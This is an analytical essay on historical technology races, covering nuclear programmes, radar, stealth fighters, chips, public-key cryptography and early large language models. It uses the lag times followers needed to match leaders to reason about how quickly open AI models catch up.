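His main example is Iraq. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the nuclear programme. He set teams against each other, and they duplicated each other's work. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, whose team was building gas centrifuges to enrich uranium, how long the first one would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had no weapons-grade uranium.

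Other explanations fit the record less well. Lack of money is an unlikely one, because Hymans points out in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the countries that built a bomb were on average poorer when they started than the ones that failed. Inexperience is also a poor explanation, because most of the later countries already had a research reactor, while the first three builders were entering a new field. Success doesn't require steady political enthusiasm either, since France tested a bomb within six years of its 1954 decision even though several prime ministers tried to ignore that decision.

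The most serious rival explanation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, together with the inspections and export controls that developed around it. Hymans thinks these measures were too weak before the 1990s to explain the slowdown, which had begun about twenty years earlier. Inspectors and Western intelligence agencies did not discover the scale of Iraq's programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

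His argument about timing works well against inspections but less well against controls on suppliers. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s, and American pressure led France to drop sales of plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan that decade. In a roundtable on the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF, the reviewer MacDonald notes that such changes are hard to separate from the American sanctions of the same period.

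Supplier controls may not have been the main thing that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Kemp (2014) studied the history of gas centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, that nearly any state could build a basic one without foreign help or controlled materials. According to MIT News, he found that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. But a centrifuge is only one part of a bomb project, and Iraq and Libya failed even though the technology was within their reach. Libya bought most of what it needed from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

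Sanctions may also have changed which countries tried to build nuclear weapons. Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear programmes, but sanctions have not stopped programmes already under way. If the threat worked best on countries with close economic ties to the West, the countries that went ahead would have been more isolated and often worse governed. The average programme would then have become slower even if no country's management had got worse.

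Management probably explains much of the difference between individual projects, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Hymans judged the quality of management after he knew which projects had failed, and people who worked on a failed project have reason to blame their superiors. He also has to treat China as an exception. He credits its success to Nie Rongzhen, a general who let experts make the technical decisions while Mao Zedong was attacking experts elsewhere.

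The slow nuclear programmes are a poor guide to the AI companies closest to the frontier, which have experienced staff, large budgets and a record of finishing models. This is true whether bad management, isolation or supplier controls caused the nuclear delays. The programmes are more relevant to a government that has never trained a large model and plans to buy the equipment and order its officials to produce one.

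### What a follower learns from a demonstration

After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. Soviet physicists had thought so for years. Brow recounts that in 1940 Igor Kurchatov, later the scientific head of the Soviet project, was confident that a bomb was possible and guessed that it would cost about as much as the country's largest hydroelectric plant. That guess was far too low, and the Soviet government limited its investment in the bomb in favour of conventional forces. After Hiroshima, it ordered that the bomb be built quickly, with the instruction "do not count the cost".

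A demonstration can also save a follower from wasted research. The Manhattan Project tried several ways to produce bomb material without knowing which would succeed. In August 1945 the US government published an official account, the Smyth Report, that outlined the main methods, so later builders could skip some dead ends. Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union far more detail.

American experts disagreed about how much this would help. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the monopoly to last at least twenty years. As late as 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to come close. In September 1945, civilian scientists at Los Alamos had pointed out that the bomb required no new fundamental principles, and judged that other countries could probably build one "within a few years". The Soviet Union tested its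 first bomb four years later. Groves was partly right about Soviet industry, but he underestimated how much Stalin would spend to make up for its weaknesses.

After underestimating how quickly a capable state could build a bomb, forecasters made the opposite mistake with less capable ones. According to Hymans, most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000. When that date passed, officials moved the forecast to 2005, then 2010, then 2015.

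A rival learns little from a demonstration it misunderstands. Britain's early-warning radar stations, called Chain Home, had tall, visible masts and transmitted on a wavelength of about 12 metres, much longer than German radar used. In the summer of 1939 a German airship flew off the British coast to listen for radar, but its receivers were set for short wavelengths. The Germans did detect the 12-metre signals, but General Wolfgang Martini, who was responsible for the search, could not believe that they came from radar.

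British officials were also slow to accept that Germany had radar. In 1939 an anonymous German scientist sent them a report on secret weapons that included radar, and the service ministries dismissed it as disinformation. Officials took British scientists' warnings about German radar seriously only in 1941, after intercepting radio traffic about particular radar sets.

This kind of mistake is much less likely with a commercial AI model, because competitors can test the model themselves, although they still have to work out how to build it.

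### Secrecy, money and organisation

Brow studied how long a state can expect a technological advantage to last. He compared early-warning radar in Britain and Germany, the first atomic weapons, and American stealth aircraft. In each case he examined four variables: political context, scientific and industrial capacity, security (the protection of secrets), and what he calls systemic integration (how well a country fits a technology into its forces and strategy).

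He put Britain's 1940 radar advantage at about nine months, the American atomic monopoly at less than five years and the stealth advantage at close to two decades. He ranked integration highest, followed by an unstable political context. He ranked industrial capacity lower because any serious competitor must already have it. He also ranked security low because he thought it could extend an advantage only slightly and that rivals would try to match or counter a technology once they had seen it work.

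The atomic case supports Brow's view of secrecy. He thinks the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb without spies, though somewhat later. Radar and stealth suggest that secrecy can matter a great deal before a technology is demonstrated. In July 1940 the head of German air force intelligence issued a survey of British air power that omitted the radar network. Brow also credits secrecy with protecting the American lead in stealth aircraft until their public success in the 1991 Gulf War. His general finding therefore holds only for technologies that rivals have already seen and understood.

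His three durations shouldn't be averaged, because they measure different things. German radar sets were more accurate than British ones in 1940, so Britain's advantage was in using radar, not in building it. He dates the end of the stealth advantage to 2002 because Russia and China had by then begun to develop countermeasures, not because either had matched the aircraft. Only the atomic monopoly is a lag in the sense used for the table.

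Radar shows how far organisation can make up for weaker equipment. Chain Home sent its reports to a central command, which directed fighters towards approaching German aircraft, so the pilots did not have to patrol all day. By 1940 Germany had 17 per cent of the world's military and industrial resources on the index that Brow used, and Britain had 9 per cent. But German air units relied mostly on their own radar and had no central system for acting on what it detected.

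Brow drew on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's page on *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises it, to adopt a military innovation a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training or operations to use it. Horowitz called the first requirement financial intensity and the second organisational capital. An innovation that is cheap and fits existing routines should spread quickly. If it is expensive, states without the money will look for alternatives, such as an ally's protection. If it requires armed services to reorganise, even rich states may be slow to adopt it.

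Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganisation, because a government can keep them outside the ordinary military command. The theory therefore predicts that rich states could adopt them without much difficulty and poorer ones would struggle. Britain, France and the Soviet Union fit that prediction, but China, which was very poor in 1964, does not. Britain has no entry in the table for submarine missiles because it bought American Polaris missiles instead of developing its own, partly because of cost.

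The theory is hard to test because organisational capital has no obvious unit. Horowitz also applied it to terrorist groups that adopted suicide bombing, using a group's age to measure its flexibility. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF objected that the management research behind the theory does not support that measure, and proposed a group's size instead. If analysts can choose the measure after seeing which groups adopted a method, they can make the theory fit almost any result.

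Horowitz thinks nuclear weapons require little organisational change in the armed forces that will use them, which is compatible with Hymans's view that the organisation of the laboratories building them decides whether a project succeeds. A state usually needs both armed forces to use nuclear weapons and a laboratory to build them. Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, others can use the model without a laboratory of their own.

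## Stealth aircraft, jet engines, computers and chips

Fighters, computers and processors have to be produced in quantity and keep working for years, whereas a first atomic bomb or satellite has to work only once. A follower that understands the design may therefore still be unable to manufacture it. The table covers technologies of this kind, using the same columns as the table of state races. Where the follower has not yet caught up, it gives the minimum lag as of December 2025.

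A stealth aircraft is shaped and coated so that it returns very little of a radar's signal. An aircraft that supercruises flies faster than sound without afterburners, which use a lot of fuel. Chipmakers name each generation of chips in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Making the newest generations requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

| Milestone | Leader | Date | Follower | Date | Lag in months |
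|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship in service | UK | 2 December 1906 | Germany | 1 October 1909 | 34 |
| The same, with steam turbines | UK | 2 December 1906 | Germany | 1 August 1912 | 68 |
| Nene jet engine, or a copy | UK | 27 October 1944 | USSR | 1948 | 38–50 |
| System/360 computers, or compatible copies | US | 1965 | USSR | 1972 | about 84 |
| First flight of a stealth combat aircraft | US (F-117) | 18 June 1981 | Russia (Su-57) | 29 January 2010 | 343 |
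| | | | China (J-20) | 11 January 2011 | 355 |
| Stealth combat aircraft in service | US (F-117) | October 1983 | China (J-20) | 28 September 2017 | 407 |
| | | | Russia (Su-57) | 25 December 2020 | 446 |
| First flight of a supersonic stealth fighter | US (F-22) | 7 September 1997 | Russia (Su-57) | 29 January 2010 | 149 |
| | | | China (J-20) | 11 January 2011 | 160 |
| Supersonic stealth fighter in service | US (F-22) | 15 December 2005 | China (J-20) | 28 September 2017 | 141 |
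| | | | Russia (Su-57) | 25 December 2020 | 180 |
| Stealth fighter with home-built engines that supercruise | US (F-22) | 15 December 2005 | China (J-20) | by September 2021, when China showed it | at most 189 |
| Stealth bomber in service | US (B-2) | 17 December 1993 | none | | more than 383 |
| Phone with a 7 nm chip on sale | Taiwan | 21 September 2018 | China | 29 August 2023 | 59 |
| Phone with a 5 nm chip on sale | Taiwan | 23 October 2020 | China | not matched | more than 61 |
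| Chips on sale from a home-built EUV machine | Netherlands | August 2019 | China | not matched | more than 75 |

A second country finished five of these seven races: battleships, the Nene, the System/360, supersonic stealth fighters and 7 nm chips. The median lag for those five is 59 months if we count battleships from 1909 and fighters from their entry into service. It rises to 84 months if we add the stealth bomber and the EUV machine as censored cases, since no second country has finished those races. In the state races, the second country's median lag was between 15 and 37 months. Seven famous cases are a small and unsystematic sample, but the difference from the state races is large.

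### Engines, computers and chips

In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union its Nene, one of the most powerful jet engines of the time. The engines arrived in 1947, and by the end of 1948 Soviet factories were making a copy, the RD-45, for the MiG-15 fighter. Soviet engineers copied the Nene quickly because they had real engines to take apart, although they had to work out for themselves which alloys would survive in the hottest parts.

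China found modern fighter engines much harder. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that an error of a tenth of a millimetre around a rotating part can matter a great deal in these engines. China had been able to study modern Rolls-Royce engines since the 1970s, and later assembled Russian Su-27 fighters under licence. In 2004 it broke off the licence to build its own version. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Su-27. China spent about $22 billion on a new fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, and one exploded in a ground test in 2015.

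A J-20 with Chinese engines appeared in public in 2021, according to *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth* (Li, 2026). A commentator on state television said those engines let the aircraft sustain supersonic cruise. Counting that as a match may be generous, since *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (Military Times, 2026) reports that a US Air Force analyst still named engine reliability as a limit on how often the J-20 can fly.

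IBM's System/360, announced in April 1964, was a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. The Soviet government decided in December 1967 to build compatible machines, the ES series, with its East European allies. Production began in 1972, so nearly half of the lag came before the work started. By then IBM had brought out a successor, System/370. Under Western export controls, Soviet engineers had to make their own circuits, but their machines used the same instructions as IBM's and so could run IBM's software, which was cheap to copy.

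The lag in chip making depends on whether the follower can buy the tools. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the 7 nm processor for an iPhone that went on sale in September 2018. The Chinese company SMIC made a comparable processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro almost five years later, though it had supplied a simpler 7 nm chip for bitcoin mining by July 2021. SMIC used imported machines for lithography, the step that prints a circuit's pattern on silicon with light.

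Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV lithography machines, and export rules stop it from selling them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. ASML built a prototype in 2001 and took about eighteen more years to get to chips on sale. Meanwhile, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used its older machines to make denser chips. A Huawei phone released in November 2025 contained SMIC's densest chip so far, but the analysis company TechInsights found that it was still much less dense than the 5 nm chips made by TSMC and Samsung.

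The 59-month lag for 7 nm chips looks less extreme when adjusted for how fast each field moves. In September 2023, a few weeks after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, Apple began selling a phone with a 3 nm chip from TSMC, two generations ahead. By TSMC's figures, those two generations multiplied the density of logic circuits by about 1.8 and 1.7, or threefold in all, which is 1.6 doublings. Kimi K2.6 was about 1.35 doublings behind the AI frontier, measured by the length of task it could handle. The two kinds of doubling aren't equivalent, but the comparison shows that much of the difference between a five-year lag in chips and a six-month lag in AI comes from the speed of the two fields.

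### How far behind was the J-20?

The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects the signal:

detection range ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only 16 per cent. To cut that range to a tenth, designers have to make the cross-section ten thousand times smaller. Brow recounts that in the early 1970s most aircraft designers thought this was not worth attempting. Engineers at Lockheed then found that flat, angled panels could reduce the cross-section enough. Their bid for a prototype contract drew on an article by a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, which American intelligence had translated in 1971, so the Soviet Union had the theory too.

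After Lockheed won the contract in 1976, the US government hid the project's existence. Alan Brown, one of the designers, said the secrecy was partly meant to keep rivals from learning that anyone had solved the problem. The resulting F-117 attack aircraft entered service in October 1983, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed F-117A Nighthawk*. The government did not reveal the aircraft until November 1988, so rivals had no public demonstration to react to for the first five years of the lag.

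The F-117 was slow and could not fight other aircraft, so the F-22 is the better match for the J-20. The F-22 first flew in September 1997 and entered service in December 2005 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-22 Raptor*). Chinese state media reported on 28 September 2017 that the J-20 was in service (Meyer, 2017, *China's Homegrown Stealth Fighter Jet Is Now in Service*). EurAsian Times says the J-20 entered service in March 2017, which would shorten its lag behind the F-22 by six months.

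The choice of first flight makes a bigger difference. The J-20 that flew in 2011 was a prototype, while the F-22 that flew in 1997 was a later development aircraft. The F-22's prototype, the YF-22, had flown in September 1990. The lag between the two prototypes is 243 months, or about twenty years, rather than the 160 months in the table. The lag between entry into service is less than twelve years.

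China's late start accounts for much of those twelve years. By Gilli and Gilli's dates, the F-22 took about twenty years from the start of the project to service, and the J-20, which China began in the late 1990s, took about as long. If the Chinese project began in 1998, it started seven years before the F-22 entered service and took nineteen years, which gives the twelve-year lag (−7 + 19 = 12). The relative lag is about 0.6, well below the 1.4 for the Soviet atomic bomb. The relative lag can be modest even for a very difficult technology, because the leader may also take a long time to develop it.

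### Why stolen designs may not be enough

Gilli and Gilli argue that followers had an "advantage of backwardness" in weapons around 1900 but no longer have it in the most advanced ones. Many scholars of international relations have held that followers have this advantage because they can skip the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, so they should catch up faster and more cheaply than the leader advanced.

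They set two conditions for profitable copying. The follower must be able to build the necessary industry, laboratories and skills fairly easily, which they call absorptive capacity. The leader's knowledge must spread before the weapon is obsolete.

Gilli and Gilli's next premise is that weapons have become vastly more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. Every part can interfere with others. There are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs among *n* parts, so going from 300 parts to 300,000 raises the number of pairs from about 45,000 to 45 billion. This growth, with the square of *n*, is slower than the "exponential" growth they describe. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers still have far more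 potential faults to find.

They argue that this complexity undermines the first condition, because the follower now needs highly specialised factories as well as money. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year, but modern military production has much less in common with civilian industry. Three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Gilli and Gilli's follow-up article in The Diplomat, *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), also points out that even a 0.1 per cent failure rate is unacceptable for the engine of a single-engine fighter.

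The second condition fails because more of the knowledge is tacit and no single person holds it. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector could bring only a fraction of what a copier would need. Leaders can lose such knowledge too. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, because it had few records of the original process and nearly all the experts had left.

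Gilli and Gilli conclude that a follower with a full set of stolen designs still has most of the work to do. It must build the specialised industry, then go through its own long process of testing and correction.

### The dreadnought and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli tested the argument by comparing two rising powers. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain commissioned in 1906, carried heavy guns of a single calibre and made older battleships obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships and had neglected several of the technologies involved, but they estimate that it copied the ship within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 per cent of British shells.

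In 2019, Gilli and Gilli judged China's J-20 stealth fighter inferior to the American F-22, citing its engines, its software, and features that made it easier to detect, especially from the side and rear. Yet China should have found copying easier than Germany had a century earlier. Between 1991 and 2017, China's military budget rose from $23 billion to $228 billion and its economy grew by 3,092 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for Germany's between 1890 and 1916. China could also buy foreign components, work with Western aerospace companies and study the wreckage of an F-117 shot down over Serbia, and its hackers stole designs of American stealth fighters.

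The savings were also small. The paper puts the price of a J-20 at $100–120 million and an F-22 at $143 million, and calls this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, though those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent. Copying the F-22 would have been expensive even for the United States. A study begun in 2017, six years after production stopped, found that restarting production would cost $10 billion.

The comparison is not clear-cut. Germany's first all-big-gun battleships had piston engines, and a German battleship with turbines like *Dreadnought*'s did not enter service until 1912. *Nassau*, the first of Germany's all-big-gun battleships, also took 26 months to build, compared with 14 for *Dreadnought*. Britain had begun designing *Dreadnought* about two years before it entered service, so Germany's relative lag was about 1.4, more than twice that of the J-20. On these figures, Germany did not copy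 faster than Britain had innovated. Gilli and Gilli would reply that Britain was drawing on fifty years of experience, which Germany had matched in far less time, and that the J-20 was not yet equal to its American counterpart. The comparison supports their claim that stolen designs no longer save a follower much time, but gives weaker support to the claim that copying used to be quick compared with inventing.

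### China since 2019

China has made considerable progress since then. The J-20A, an upgraded version of its stealth fighter, flew in a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026. A second stealth fighter, the J-35A, also took part. *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) describes a J-20 fleet that is still growing quickly. A larger stealth jet, the J-36, first appeared in public in December 2024. China is testing it and refining its design, according to *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights Into* (Trevithick, 2026). The United States has flown secret demonstrators for its own next fighter, so outsiders can't tell which country is ahead.

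This progress is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's argument, which was that copying was slow and expensive but China was not bound to fail. It also shows that an assessment of an ongoing race can quickly become outdated. Their article appeared about a year and a half after the J-20 entered service, when its intended engines were not ready.

It is also hard to tell a failed copy from a different design. Gilli and Gilli treat the J-20's small forward wings as a sign of poor design, because such wings make an aircraft easier to detect from the front. But the J-20 is longer than the F-22, and its designers may have accepted a larger radar echo in exchange for other qualities. If they never intended to duplicate the F-22, the differences between the two aircraft are poor evidence of a failed copy.

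Demand also varied. Few countries expected to need an aircraft that could evade advanced air defences, and even the United States built only 195 F-22s. The Soviet Union is the clearest example of a state with other priorities. Brow believes it had the science and industry to build stealth aircraft but preferred to spend on air defence. The lags of more than 340 months behind the F-117 are far too long to use as forecasts for a determined follower, because they include a decade in which the main rival was hardly trying to match it, followed by the economic collapse of the 1990s.

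### Countering instead of copying

A state can end a rival's advantage by finding a way to defeat the technology, without acquiring it. Brow dates the American stealth advantage from the mid-1980s, when US intelligence was confident that the Soviet Union was years behind, to 2002. The end date marks a counter of this kind. Neither Russia nor China had comparable stealth fighters by then, as Russia was only starting work on the Su-57 and China's J-20 was nine years from its first flight.

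The 2002 date is approximate. Brow chose it partly because an American think tank published its first papers that year on layered defences designed to keep American forces at a distance. He considered 1999, when Serbian forces shot down the F-117, but decided that one loss did not end the stealth advantage, and he attributed that loss partly to poor mission planning. By 2026, countermeasures still had not clearly overcome stealth. Major Derek Ecklebe, the Air Force analyst quoted by Military Times, said that new sensors for detecting stealth aircraft were unproven or had serious limits, although he considered China's defences formidable because they combine many kinds of sensor.

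Even if Brow's date were exact, it would mark when rivals could counter stealth, while the dates in the table mark when they matched it. Counting from the F-117's entry into service, rivals took about nineteen years to counter stealth by Brow's date, and almost 34 to put a stealth aircraft of their own into service. A country with a good counter can protect its own territory but still cannot send an undetected aircraft over someone else's. Forecasts about open-weight models need the time to a match, because the question is when anyone will be able to use an ability that only closed models have now. Defences against that ability may be ready before or after the match.

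### The parts of AI that have to be manufactured

Chip making fits this class well. A country that cannot buy EUV machines has to develop the light source, the mirrors and the precision mechanics, and then run the process thousands of times to learn why chips fail. Stolen drawings would help it less than the years of experience inside ASML, its suppliers and TSMC. Large data centres fit the class less well. They need a lot of equipment and electricity and take a long time to build, but a follower can buy most of the parts or rent an existing centre.

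Training a frontier model falls in between. It requires long experimentation and experienced teams, as aircraft development does, but it doesn't require the specialised production that Gilli and Gilli found in weapons, because developers use commercial chips. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on chips designed by the American company Nvidia and made by TSMC. A developer whose country's chipmakers are years behind can therefore be only months behind in models, as long as it can get chips from abroad.

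Copying a finished model does not belong to the class, because someone with the model's weights needs only suitable machines to run it, whereas someone with complete drawings of an F-22 still has to build the aircraft. Owners of ES computers likewise needed only their compatible machines to run copies of IBM's software.

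## Ciphers, industrial know-how and earlier AI systems

The table covers ciphers and AI systems, which spread mainly as information. Someone who learns a new way to make or break codes, for example, can use it without building a factory. In the cipher cases, outsiders made the same discovery independently, so the lag is the time to rediscovery or publication. GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency.

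| Milestone | Leader | Date | Follower | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ | January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman | June 1976 | 77 |
| Practical public-key encryption | GCHQ | 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 4 April 1977 | 40 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM | by 1974 | Academic researchers | 1990 | about 192 |
| GPT-3 (text) | OpenAI | May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher | December 2020 | 7 |
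| | | | Meta's OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 |
| AlphaFold 2 (protein structures) | DeepMind | 30 November 2020 | RoseTTAFold | June 2021 | about 7, not a full match |
| DALL-E 2 (images) | OpenAI | 6 April 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 22 August 2022 | 4.5 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| | | | Updated R1 | 28 May 2025 | 8.5 |

### A cipher invented twice

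Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the secret setting that scrambles and unscrambles the messages. Armed forces had to distribute enormous numbers of keys. Public-key cryptography removes this need, because the recipient can announce one key for scrambling messages and keep a different one secret for reading them.

Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s everyone, including him, thought secure communication required a shared secret, so nobody looked for an alternative. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report. Its unknown author had suggested that the person receiving a telephone call could add noise to the line and subtract it at their own end. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, yet the speakers would need no shared secret. Ellis saw that the recipient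 could take part in scrambling a written message too. In January 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle, using look-up tables far too large to build.

His colleague Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, supplied a practical method. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and announces their product, *N*. The sender turns a message *C*, written as a number, into

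*D* = remainder when *C*^*N* is divided by *N*

Anyone can do this step, but reversing it requires *P* and *Q*, and if the primes are large enough, working them out from *N* takes far too long. If *P* is 5 and *Q* is 7, then *N* is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18. The recipient uses the two primes to calculate two decoding powers, 5 and 3. Dividing 18^5 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 18^3 by 5. The only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 7 or 5 is 2, the original message.

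The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography openly in June 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a practical method, now called RSA, in April 1977. Ellis regards RSA and the GCHQ method as variants of each other. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, and Diffie and Hellman had known nothing about it, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The agency therefore kept its work secret for over 20 years, but outside researchers had a practical method less than three and a half years after GCHQ did.

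These dates depend partly on GCHQ's word. Campbell (1999) reports in *Going to war over prime numbers* that the agency published electronic versions of its early papers but would not supply the originals. The historian Judith Field called this refusal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Diffie nevertheless accepted the claim of earlier invention.

GCHQ did little with its lead. According to Campbell, a leading American designer of arms-control verification systems first heard of the idea from *Scientific American* and began work on it immediately. By 1986, American monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan used RSA.

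Secrecy also seems to have slowed the inventors. GCHQ took 46 months to get from the idea to a practical method, while the open researchers took ten. Williamson, one of the GCHQ inventors, proposed a second method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974), two months after Cocks's. He later found a simpler way for two people to agree on a key. But when he wrote it up in August 1976, he admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from a better number theorist, and he could not ask one outside the agency. Diffie and Hellman published the same key-agreement method three months later.

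### An attack kept secret for sixteen years

The second cipher case lasted much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted as a national standard in 1977. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) reveals that he and the other designers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

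An attacker who uses it has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the results differ. DES mixes message bits with key bits by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. For two messages *a* and *b* and an unknown key *k*,

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out of the difference between the messages, so the attacker can follow that difference into the cipher without knowing the key. DES then passes the bits through a set of look-up tables, which scramble the difference. IBM chose the tables so that for any input difference, at most eight of the 32 pairs of inputs with that difference would produce the same output difference. An attacker's best guess at the output difference is therefore right at most a quarter of the time at each table, and the attacker has to guess right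 at many tables in a row. When the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir devised such an attack on the full cipher, it needed about 160 trillion chosen messages.

After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, IBM kept its reasons for choosing these tables secret. The attack they were meant to stop worked against many other ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the American advantage in codebreaking. But the US government published the cipher, including the tables, so anyone could examine it. Researchers worked out several of IBM's design rules from the tables, and many people suspected that the secrecy hid a deliberate weakness. Biham and Shamir were investigating the attack by 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990. Outsiders could therefore study a working example of the defence for more than a decade before they published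 the attack.

Two cases can't establish how long agencies usually keep a discovery to themselves, especially since historians know of these two only because the people involved eventually spoke. The record omits any technique that an agency still hides and nobody else has rediscovered, so the true average may be longer. Outsiders can also be ahead without knowing it. Ellis acknowledges that GCHQ had not anticipated another type of public-key cipher, which Hellman and Ralph Merkle presented in 1977, although it proved weak.

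### What copying costs a company

Most companies cannot keep a discovery to themselves for that long, because they have to sell something. In a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how fast industrial information leaks. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned the details of how a new product or process worked within about a year.

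A 1981 study by Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, summarised in Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, helps show how much of the leader's effort a copier can avoid. They examined 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already copied 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated how much time and money a copy would take. The study covered only legal imitation and included all its costs, from research to starting up production and marketing. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's own research, if it did any, to the day its product went on sale.

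Imitators spent on average about 65 per cent as much money as the innovator and about 70 per cent as much time. But for about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40 per cent as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator's long experience with similar products had given it know-how that was not in its patents.

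Patents were a modest obstacle to imitation. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent in the median case, and by about 30 per cent for prescription drugs. Competitors copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the application would have disclosed what the firm was keeping secret.

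The 70 per cent figure covers only the follower's development time, so the lag also depends on when the follower starts. Suppose a leader takes three years to develop a product and a rival needs 70 per cent as long, or about 25 months. If the rival starts when the product goes on sale, it will finish about 25 months behind. If it learns of the project after 15 months, the middle of the range in Mansfield's 1985 study, and starts at once, it will finish only about four months behind. The four-month figure is somewhat optimistic, because a rival that starts early has no finished product to examine. Even so, learning of a project early can shorten the lag far more than any plausible reduction in development time.

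Copying has also become much faster, at least for commercial products. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time between the commercial introduction of 46 major product innovations in the United States and the arrival of later competitors. That interval fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, helped by larger markets.

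This trend is the opposite of the one Gilli and Gilli describe for weapons, which became harder to copy during the same century. Both findings can be true, because a firm enters a market when it sells any competing product, even an inferior one, whereas a fighter aircraft inferior to its rival may be of little use. The products also differed in complexity. AI models resemble the commercial products in one important way, because a slightly worse model can still find many users, including people who want to misuse it.

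### GPT-3 and its first open equivalents

In May 2020, OpenAI published an account of the design and training of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, but did not release the weights or the training code. Ben Cottier traced the spread of nine models of this kind, including GPT-3, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022).

Google's DeepMind was the first to follow, with a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. It did not announce Gopher for another year and did not release the weights. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, appeared in May 2022, 23 months after the original. Meta gave the full-sized model only to researchers who applied for it, so anyone who wanted to download an equivalent without asking permission had to wait longer.

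Whether OPT-175B matched GPT-3 is also doubtful. The study counted it as equally good, but Cottier later wrote that he would probably not have classed it as a successful replication if he had started the project again. If he is right, open models trailed GPT-3 by more than 23 months.

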